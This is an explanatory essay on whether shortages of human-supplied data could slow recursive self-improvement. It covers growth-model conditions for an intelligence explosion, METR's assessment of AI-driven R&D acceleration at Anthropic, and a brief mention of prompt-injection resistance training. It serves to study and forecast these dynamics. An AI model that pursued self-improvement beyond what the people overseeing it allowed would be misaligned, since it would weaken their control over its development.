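# Whether AI systems could improve themselves faster than humans can supply the data they need

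## What the question asks, and how AI systems use data

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. An early form already exists at the leading AI companies, where models write code, run experiments and help train the models that will replace them. Some forecasters expect this loop to speed up sharply. But training has so far depended on material that people write, grade, build or record, and the supply of that material grows slowly. Whether this slow growth would hold back self-improvement is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "data" means.

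Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control of the work. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One year of faster progress also doesn't show whether each improvement in AI is speeding up the next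 or the company has had a one-time gain from better tools.

### Definitions of recursive self-improvement

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than today's AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

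Good's argument leaves out anything such a machine might need besides intelligence, and later critics have focused on this omission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of a necessary input. The inputs it lists include data, human labour and several kinds of computing power.

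The name "recursive self-improvement" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used the phrase "recursive self-enhancement" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) to describe what a "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself, would do. By 2007 he was writing "recursive self-improvement". According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of a post he wrote in December 2008, a capable process applied to itself should either flatline or "FOOM" (improve explosively), and is very unlikely to produce progress on a human scale. A data shortage is one thing that could lead to the intermediate outcome he thought improbable.

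People today use the term "recursive self-improvement" in at least three ways, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about whether it "has started". In a research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sort these uses by how strong the feedback must be. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, apply the term whenever a model's capabilities contribute to improving models. Others require feedback strong enough that growth itself keeps speeding up. A third group reserves the term for full autonomy.

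Nathan Lambert's definition, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, requires accelerating feedback. Models must create further models in a closed loop, each generation must bring larger improvements than the one before, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. He thinks real AI development does not meet this definition, because friction builds up as companies add more agents and computing power. The full-autonomy definition comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which describes a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. They trace a path towards it from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. They place Anthropic at this last stage, short of a closed loop. Clark has used a looser definition elsewhere. *Definitions of Recursive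 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of 28 publications, quotes him distinguishing the "maximalist" version, full autonomy, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies merely compounds.

Whether a data shortage could prevent recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. If any feedback is enough, no shortage can prevent it, because it is already happening. On Lambert's definition, a shortage could prevent it, because a process with persistent friction does not qualify. Anthropic's full-autonomy definition does not settle whether an AI system would count if it designed its successor unaided but had to pay thousands of experts to write exercises for it.

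Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They derive a formal condition for it. Self-sustaining acceleration is the more useful concept here because a process can be recursive, and even fully automated, without accelerating.

### What people supply at each stage of training

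A language model goes through several kinds of training, and people contribute something different to each.

Pre-training is the first stage and the largest. Engineers gather trillions of tokens from websites, books, papers and code. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training reduces the average of

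$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

over the whole collection, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nobody has to label anything, since the text already contains the right answer at every position. What people supply is the text, and nearly all of them wrote it for other readers, with no model in mind.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, which is not always helpful. Given a question, it may well produce four more, as if it were completing an exam paper. Companies therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are worked examples made by people, such as a request with a good answer, a software fault with its repair, or the series of clicks that books a flight. The training objective is still next-token prediction, usually counted only over the answer. These collections are tiny compared with a pre-training set, but each example takes working time from someone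 who knows the subject. Because the model learns by imitation, it picks up the demonstrators' mistakes as well as their skill.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it generates itself. It produces an answer or a series of actions, a scorer turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. People supply the tasks and some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

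Sometimes the means is human judgement. Graders look at two answers, $A$ and $B$, and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model $r$, to their choices, commonly by assuming that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that a larger gap in score means a more confident preference. The reward model can then score far more answers than the graders ever could, though it knows their preferences only as well as their choices reveal them.

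In other cases an automatic check scores the model's output. A unit test runs the program the model has written, or a proof checker goes through its proof line by line. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it scales well where such checks exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that training models on their own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

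Tasks and scorer often come together as an RL environment, a simulated workplace or set of tasks with built-in scoring. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these environments to video games, which a model can replay faster than any physical task allows. The environments are still slow to build. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes them for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that the need for human expertise heavily limits the work. He gave the example of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The tasks for this training have to come from specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few of them to hire.

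The stages also differ in how much a model learns from each piece of data. A page of text gives it several hundred predictions to make, each of which can be checked. A software task that takes an hour may yield only a single score at the end, so the model needs many attempts. The tasks also can't be too easy or too hard, because a model learns little from tasks it always completes or always fails.

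### Three things called human data

Statements such as "AI is running out of human data" conflate three very different kinds of data. The first is text that people wrote for their own purposes. The second is judgements and tasks that people produce specifically for AI training. The third is observations of the world that people or instruments record, such as temperatures, X-rays, crash reports and clinical trial outcomes. Developers can fairly directly pay for more judgements and tasks. Money buys very little more of the text that people wrote last century, and it can't speed up observations that depend on how fast a tree or a tumour grows.

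A system can need one of these and hardly any of the others. AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer, studied no human games. Its designers gave it a single task, defined by the rules of chess and what counts as a win, and it played against itself. It needed no observations either, because it could compute the consequence of any move exactly from the rules.

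Published papers can suggest a drug that may slow ageing, and experienced researchers can criticise the design of its trial, but they still have to see what happens to the patients to learn whether the drug works. Transformer gives the example of a 60-year wait. A system much cleverer than any pharmacologist might choose better compounds and waste fewer trials, but it would still have to wait for the results, as people on both sides of the argument mostly accept. Conversely, a statistician does not need a trillion words of web text to see whether the treated group outlived the control group.

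Some aims depend on human judgement. If the aim is a summary that readers find helpful, no instrument can replace asking readers what helps them or watching what they do.

These kinds of data overlap. A medical journal is text that also records observations, so pre-training has already given language models a lot of second-hand evidence about the world, though only from observations that somebody made and wrote down.

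### Quantity, quality and coverage

All three kinds of data can improve in quantity, quality or coverage. Quantity means more of the same, quality means better examples of skills already in the data, and coverage means examples of skills not yet in it. For a model that is learning to do AI research, another million ordinary Python functions would add quantity. Solutions to the same programming problems by excellent engineers, each with thorough tests and a note on why the obvious approach fails, would add quality. A record of how a team keeps a very large computing cluster running through a week of failures would add coverage, because the engineers who can do this have written down little of what they know.

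These shortages call for different remedies. Suppose a new algorithm improves sample efficiency, so that a learner needs only a tenth as much data to reach a given level of skill. The existing stock of Python then goes ten times as far, but the algorithm doesn't help where there is no data at all. Filtering out bad examples raises quality but doesn't increase coverage, and it reduces coverage if the filter discards rare material.

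Coverage is harder to determine than this arithmetic suggests, because whether the data has a gap depends on the learner. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars took many orders of magnitude more data. Teenagers already have years of experience with moving objects and other people, and most of it transfers to driving. A future system that transfers its knowledge as well as they do may need only a few examples to learn a new skill, while one that doesn't will need a large collection for each skill. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects the data constraint to ease quickly, and Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, does not. Much of their disagreement is about how well future systems will transfer what they know.

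### The possible answers

Data could stop AI progress from accelerating if that progress required some kind of data that AI systems could not make a substitute for and people could not supply much faster than they do now. Progress would then continue, but only as fast as the data arrived.

A weaker possibility is that the missing data can be produced, but only after months or years of recording experts, building environments and running experiments. Transformer finds that optimists and sceptics are mostly arguing about this delay. The optimists think the transformation of the world could start within months of AI taking over its own research, while the sceptics guess five years, twenty or longer.

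A shortage of data could also confine the acceleration to certain fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in work that is easy to verify, such as optimising algorithms and much of mathematics and programming. Since this includes part of AI research itself, AI systems could keep improving themselves while medicine, management or manufacturing fell behind for lack of data. They allow that progress might eventually spread to those fields. The same shortage could therefore both confine the acceleration and delay it, and which effect is visible might depend on the field and the year.

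Finally, data might hardly matter. Better learning algorithms could cut the need for data faster than that need grows, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress so far has, in effect, let models learn more from the same data. Progress might also hit another limit first. Anthropic describes a future, which it considers unlikely, in which progress stalls because chips or electricity run short, or because more computing power and data cannot produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Overcoming that last obstacle would take a new idea, perhaps a successor to the Transformer, the network design that current frontier models use.

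## How AI-driven research could accelerate, and where data enters the model

Cunningham and colleagues derive their condition for self-sustaining acceleration by starting with a standard equation from the economics of growth and adding to it piece by piece. Data enters the model in one place, so the model shows what effect a data shortage would need to have to prevent an acceleration.

### Progress with human researchers only

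Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, is the quantity that grows in the model. It is the inverse of the training compute (the computing work spent on training) a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. $A$ doubles if a new method gets the same result with half the compute. As one yardstick, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

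In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how researchers add to a stock of ideas. For AI it reads

$$\dot A = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises and $L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent on $A$ measures how past progress affects the next discovery. Past progress can help, for instance when a faster training method lets people test their next idea sooner. It can also hurt, because people find the easy ideas first.

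The exponent on $A$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in $\dot A$ caused by a 1% change in $A$ with the other inputs fixed. If it is 0.4, a 1% rise in $A$ makes improvements arrive 0.4% faster, but they add to a stock that is 1% larger, so the growth rate $\dot A/A$ falls by about 0.6%. The growth rate rises by itself only if the elasticity is above 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

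Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found the elasticity to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Estimates based on past progress in software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when they exclude other feedback. On this evidence, steady progress has depended on a growing research effort.

### The loop through AI capability

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI do some of the research. AI capability, $C$, depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, $T$. Capability in turn contributes to new algorithms, alongside human labour. A better algorithm therefore affects the next discovery by two routes. One is the direct effect in Jones's equation. The other runs through capability: a 1% rise in $A$ raises $C$ by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ per cent, and each per cent of $C$ raises $\dot A$ by $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ per cent. Multiplying along the loop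 and adding the direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in $A$, with human labour and training compute fixed:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of capability on discovery is 1.2, and the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.6. The sum is $0.4 + 1.2 \times 0.6 = 1.12$, and progress accelerates. If scarce data reduces the effect of algorithms on capability to 0.4, the sum becomes $0.4 + 1.2 \times 0.4 = 0.88$, and progress slows, even though AI researchers at any given level of capability are as useful as before. With the other two numbers unchanged, the break-even value for the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.5.

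Suppose the first doubling of $A$ takes a year in both cases. With a sum of 1.12, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, so ten doublings take about seven years. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into twelve and a half years. With a sum of 0.88, each doubling takes about 9% longer than the one before, so ten take about fifteen years. Even in this case, a fizzle, algorithms would become about a thousand times as efficient over those fifteen years.

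The condition describes only one moment, because the elasticities can change as $A$ grows. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", since AI is likely to help with some parts of training more than others. If a training process has two equally costly steps and AI drives the cost of one to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient, and stays there until somebody improves the other step. They expect AI to help most where improvements are cheap to verify, such as in running a finished model at lower cost, and least in designing new architectures. In their rough calibration with real figures, the loop is below the threshold for now but strengthening.

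### How a fixed supply of data caps growth

In a fuller version of the model, data, $D$, is an input to capability, while human researchers and the computing power for experiments are inputs to the step that turns capability into new algorithms. A data shortage therefore affects $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, the link that fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in the example. The condition for acceleration keeps the same form, and the question is how quickly that link weakens if algorithms keep improving while the data stays the same.

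The answer depends on how well computing power can replace data. Cunningham and colleagues do not commit to a formula for this, but economists often use a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which sets how far inputs can replace each other. Let $X = A \times T$ be effective compute, the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. With equal weights on the two inputs,

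$$C = \left[\tfrac12 X^{\rho} + \tfrac12 D^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ the inputs are interchangeable. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $\sqrt{XD}$, where more compute always increases output, but by less and less. When $\rho$ is negative, each input depends on the other, so a fixed amount of one caps the output.

Take $\rho = -1$ and fix data at 1. The formula becomes

$$C = \frac{2}{1/X + 1/D}$$

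Raising effective compute from 1 to 10 increases capability only from 1 to 1.82. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.98, and no amount of compute would bring it to 2.

This ceiling begins to slow the loop long before capability reaches it. In this example the elasticity of capability to effective compute is $D/(X+D)$, which is 0.5 when compute and data are equal and 0.09 once compute has grown tenfold. With the same invented numbers for the other two links, the sum in the condition above falls from 1.0 to 0.51. The drop in elasticity from 0.6 to 0.4, which turned an acceleration into a fizzle, takes only a 2.25-fold increase in effective compute with no new data. A real acceleration could therefore end after little more than one doubling of effective compute.

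That result depends heavily on the exponent. With equal weights and the fixed input at 1, the ceiling is 2 at an exponent of −1, but 4 at −0.5, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula, with compute rather than data as the fixed input and the speed of software progress as the output. It cites economists' estimates of the exponent for other parts of the economy, which range from −1.2 to −0.15 and would cap progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's speed. An exponent of −1 is therefore near the pessimistic end of that range, and applying any of these figures to training data is a guess.

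Forethought also gives reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to compute. Researchers often estimated the exponent where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change the mix of inputs by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, possibly because firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful. The estimates also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence. Finally, there may be several ways to improve AI, so developers could choose the one that depends least on the scarce input. Forethought guesses that the exponent for compute is between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would barely affect the early stages of an explosion.

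Some of this also applies to data. A company short of expert demonstrations may be able to build automatic checks instead, which is the kind of reorganising Forethought has in mind. The point about smarter workers is harder to apply, because they help only if intelligence can substitute for missing data, which is the question in dispute.

### When better algorithms also stretch the data

The ceiling of 2 assumes that better algorithms make compute go further but do nothing for data. Progress is "data-augmenting" if it also makes each unit of data go further, as when a new training method lets a model learn from one textbook what previously took two. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress has been data-augmenting. Cunningham and colleagues take this argument to imply that data will not become a bottleneck.

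In the CES example, data-augmenting progress replaces $D$ with $B \times D$, where $B$ measures how effectively the system uses each unit of data. If $B$ doubles, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4, and tenfold effective compute gives a capability of 3.33 instead of 1.82. If $B$ rises in proportion to $A$, the ceiling disappears, and algorithms ten times as good make the system ten times as capable with no new data.

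Between these cases, data efficiency rises with algorithmic efficiency but more slowly. Suppose that a 1% rise in $A$ makes data go $\theta$ per cent further, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Capability can still grow without limit, because the ceiling keeps rising. But as compute becomes abundant and data stays scarce, the strength of the link from algorithms to capability falls to $\theta$. In the invented example the condition becomes $0.4 + 1.2\,\theta > 1$, so the acceleration lasts only if $\theta$ is above 0.5. Data could therefore still be a bottleneck even though most progress saves some data, because it may not save enough to keep the acceleration going.

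A data shortage might raise $\theta$ by giving researchers more reason to look for methods that need less data, although they might not find any. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a similar possibility for computing power. Past algorithms have helped most at large scale, which suggests that progress would stall if compute stopped growing. But researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing, and with a fixed supply they would have had more reason to look for methods that needed less compute.

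Treating data as a single number leaves out differences in coverage and quality. A missing skill and a small quantity of data look the same in the model. Cunningham and colleagues list separating the quality of data from its quantity as future work.

The other complication is that nobody observes $A$ directly. Researchers usually estimate it as the part of the rise in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain, so gains from better data get counted as gains from better algorithms. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, some of the past growth in $A$ came from people who filtered, wrote and bought better data. To reproduce that part, even a million automated researchers would have to automate the production of data as well as work on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think this may be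 possible for the data used after pre-training, but filtering web text looks to them like a one-time gain.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

So far $C$ has stood for everything an AI system can do, but the loop uses only the skills that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into narrow capability, $C_1$, which feeds back into research, and broad capability, $C_2$, which determines what AI contributes to the economy. The condition for algorithms to accelerate is the same as before, with $C_1$ in place of $C$. Because $C_2$ does not appear in this condition, narrow capability can accelerate even if broad capability does not.

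For broad capability to accelerate too, the gains in algorithms have to keep carrying over to it. The condition gets an extra term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

The new term measures how the effect of algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve, and it is negative if that effect shrinks. If the new term is −0.2 in the accelerating example, the total falls from 1.12 to 0.92. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, they improve about 32% faster than at the start, but each improvement adds only 63% as much to broad capability as it did at first. Broad capability then grows about 17% more slowly than at the start, even though a chart of algorithmic efficiency would show an acceleration.

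Cunningham and colleagues give data as their reason for expecting a negative term. The usual methods might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where computers already do well, but not in other practical fields, because of "unmodeled data bottlenecks". The equation can therefore show the effect of a data shortage, but the size of the shortage has to come from outside the model.

The split between narrow and broad progress may also be too sharp. A narrow system optimized only for benchmarks could, for example, discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning while people use it. This would ease the data shortage in the broad fields, and Cunningham and colleagues mention it as one way that narrow progress could quickly become broad.

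### Paying for more data

All the versions above hold the amount of data constant. But a company whose models improve can earn more and spend the money on hiring experts, licensing archives and commissioning RL environments. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate loop, in which greater capability raises economic output, output pays for new data, and the larger stock of data raises capability further. A parallel loop runs through training compute. Output, $Y$, can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one company. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Maryam Farboodi and colleagues on a cheaper source, the data that economic activity generates as it grows.

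With these loops the condition becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + R > 1$$

The first term is the earlier research loop, rearranged. The second is the money spent on training compute and data, and $R$ is the gain from buying more chips for research.

In the earlier example where data was scarce, the first term is $0.48/0.6 = 0.8$, too low to sustain an acceleration. At this point, the CES formula implies that 1% more training compute adds 0.4% to capability and 1% more data adds 0.6%. If 1% more capability also brings in 0.25% more revenue, and we leave out $R$, then spending on compute adds $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.10$ and spending on data adds $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates. Without the spending on data, the total would be only 0.90, which is too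 low.

This effect depends on how easily companies can turn money into data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that data accumulates in proportion to output, so 1% more revenue makes new data arrive 1% faster. If it arrived only 0.5% faster, perhaps because the same few specialists were already fully booked, data's contribution would fall to 0.075 and the total to 0.975. How strongly data supply responds to revenue differs between kinds of data, and the researchers found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

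The condition also leaves out time. It gives the direction of growth if the loops keep running, but treats a loop that takes three years the same as one that takes three weeks. Revenue has to come in before anyone can spend it, and experts then have to do the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, which is one reason they calibrate the model without them. Even if AI revenue could eventually buy enough data, a shortage might still delay the acceleration by years.

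### Data in other models of the loop

Most other models of this loop do not include data as a separate input, although the papers presenting them recognize the problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, warns that limits on the growth of computing power or data may slow software progress.

The best-known threshold comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability that comes from better software alone, with no additional chips. They illustrate it with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Because each doubling also doubles the number of researchers, progress accelerates only if each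 doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and later ones take even less time. Continued indefinitely, that sequence would mathematically reach infinite progress after eight months.

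Eth and Davidson summarize this contest with a parameter, $r$, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. An explosion requires $r$ above 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with $r = 0.7$, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days with $r = 3$. The research group Epoch estimated $r$ from past progress in image recognition, with a median of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson add an allowance for gains that these figures miss and guess, with high uncertainty, that $r$ is about 1 to 4.

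The threshold is simpler than that of Cunningham and colleagues because Eth and Davidson use different units, counting software as having doubled when the AI workforce can do twice as much research. By definition, the link from better software to more research then has a strength of 1, so a data shortage cannot weaken it and can only show up as a lower $r$.

Eth and Davidson's estimates of $r$ include the effect of data but don't separate it out. They count better training data, and techniques for obtaining it, as part of software, but group larger amounts of data with larger amounts of computing power. The past gains behind their estimates came in years when developers also had a growing supply of human data. They take seriously the possibility that past software gains depended on a growing supply of chips and might dry up without it. If past gains also depended on growing data, $r$ would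 be lower for a workforce of AI researchers whose data had stopped growing. The estimates don't show how much lower, because only one of them, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, measures savings in training data rather than in compute.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) look beyond software to a network of research sectors, where discoveries and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. They assume that ideas get harder to find, as Jones's equation allows. Automation counteracts this through a technological loop between the sectors and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

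One simulation produces a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. It takes its parameters from trends in AI progress and assumes that AI has fully automated software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The result shows that the feedback loops would need little automation outside software, but the simulation is simple and does not predict whether software research will be fully automated.

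The paper's abstract does not mention training data, but its mathematical framework can include it. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework with data as one of the stocks that accumulate. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. A data shortage could prevent AI from doing so, because a system may not be able to take over a task until somebody has supplied examples of it or a way to score it.

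Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop roughly a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology roughly 65%, and the production of more chips roughly 80%. None of the three is a data loop, so the higher odds for chips do not show that chips would help if data were the scarce input.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Earlier, simpler models treat the two as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model, and the paper rejects that as implausible. The distinction also helps show where a data shortage could matter, because running twice as many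 copies of an AI researcher takes no new data, but teaching it a kind of research it can't yet do may take a lot.

Like the other models, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It adds the length of the development cycle, which is the time from one generation of AI systems to the next. When research is already very fast, that length limits how quickly the gains can compound. If each new generation has to wait six months for experts to finish its training tasks, faster AI researchers cannot make the cycle shorter than six months.

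## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Testing the condition for self-sustaining acceleration takes numbers that only a few companies have. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at many of them. From 12 August to 29 October, METR reviewed the company's records and interviewed about 15 of its employees, and it published its assessment on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the records, which included benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures for training compute, code output, staff surveys, and the history of the company's algorithmic and data efficiency. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

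Anthropic invited METR to do the study. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and tokens. METR drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

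### How METR reached its estimate

The public part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It means progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate took one year.

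Unreleased models make a large difference to this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical card for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer internal models. Those models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, with the Mythos model, and no other change of pace, though thezvi concedes that one could still argue this from public models alone.

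The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would inflate the ratio.

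Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This headline estimate is a judgement that draws on evidence outsiders can't see.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and it estimates, again subjectively, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the effect by October 2026. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

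### What Anthropic had said

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

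According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), meeting that threshold requires progress to be running at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Based on the public report, she judges that Anthropic has met the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

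Much of this disagreement comes from wording and dates. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore truthfully deny that AI by itself had produced a sustained doubling, while METR could call the overall pace about double. METR also had newer models to work with. The Indian Express reports that two of the unreleased models finished training between August and October, after those in the risk report. But some disagreement remains, since METR also judged that the August report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

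### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of the whole company, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

AI capabilities improve partly through more training compute and partly through better algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to supply 60% of this progress. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.7 times as fast, because their contribution must rise from 0.6 to 1.6 times the old total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

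Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that speed would then require researchers to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour boost must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary boost would reach about tenfold after several months, with wide uncertainty.

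Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. They voted by emoji, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the report's staff survey showed little, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

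Other estimates of individual productivity gains are lower. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain with the Mythos Preview model, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on even a fourfold gain, if that means AI is as valuable as speeding up all of every employee's work fourfold, including meetings and thinking.

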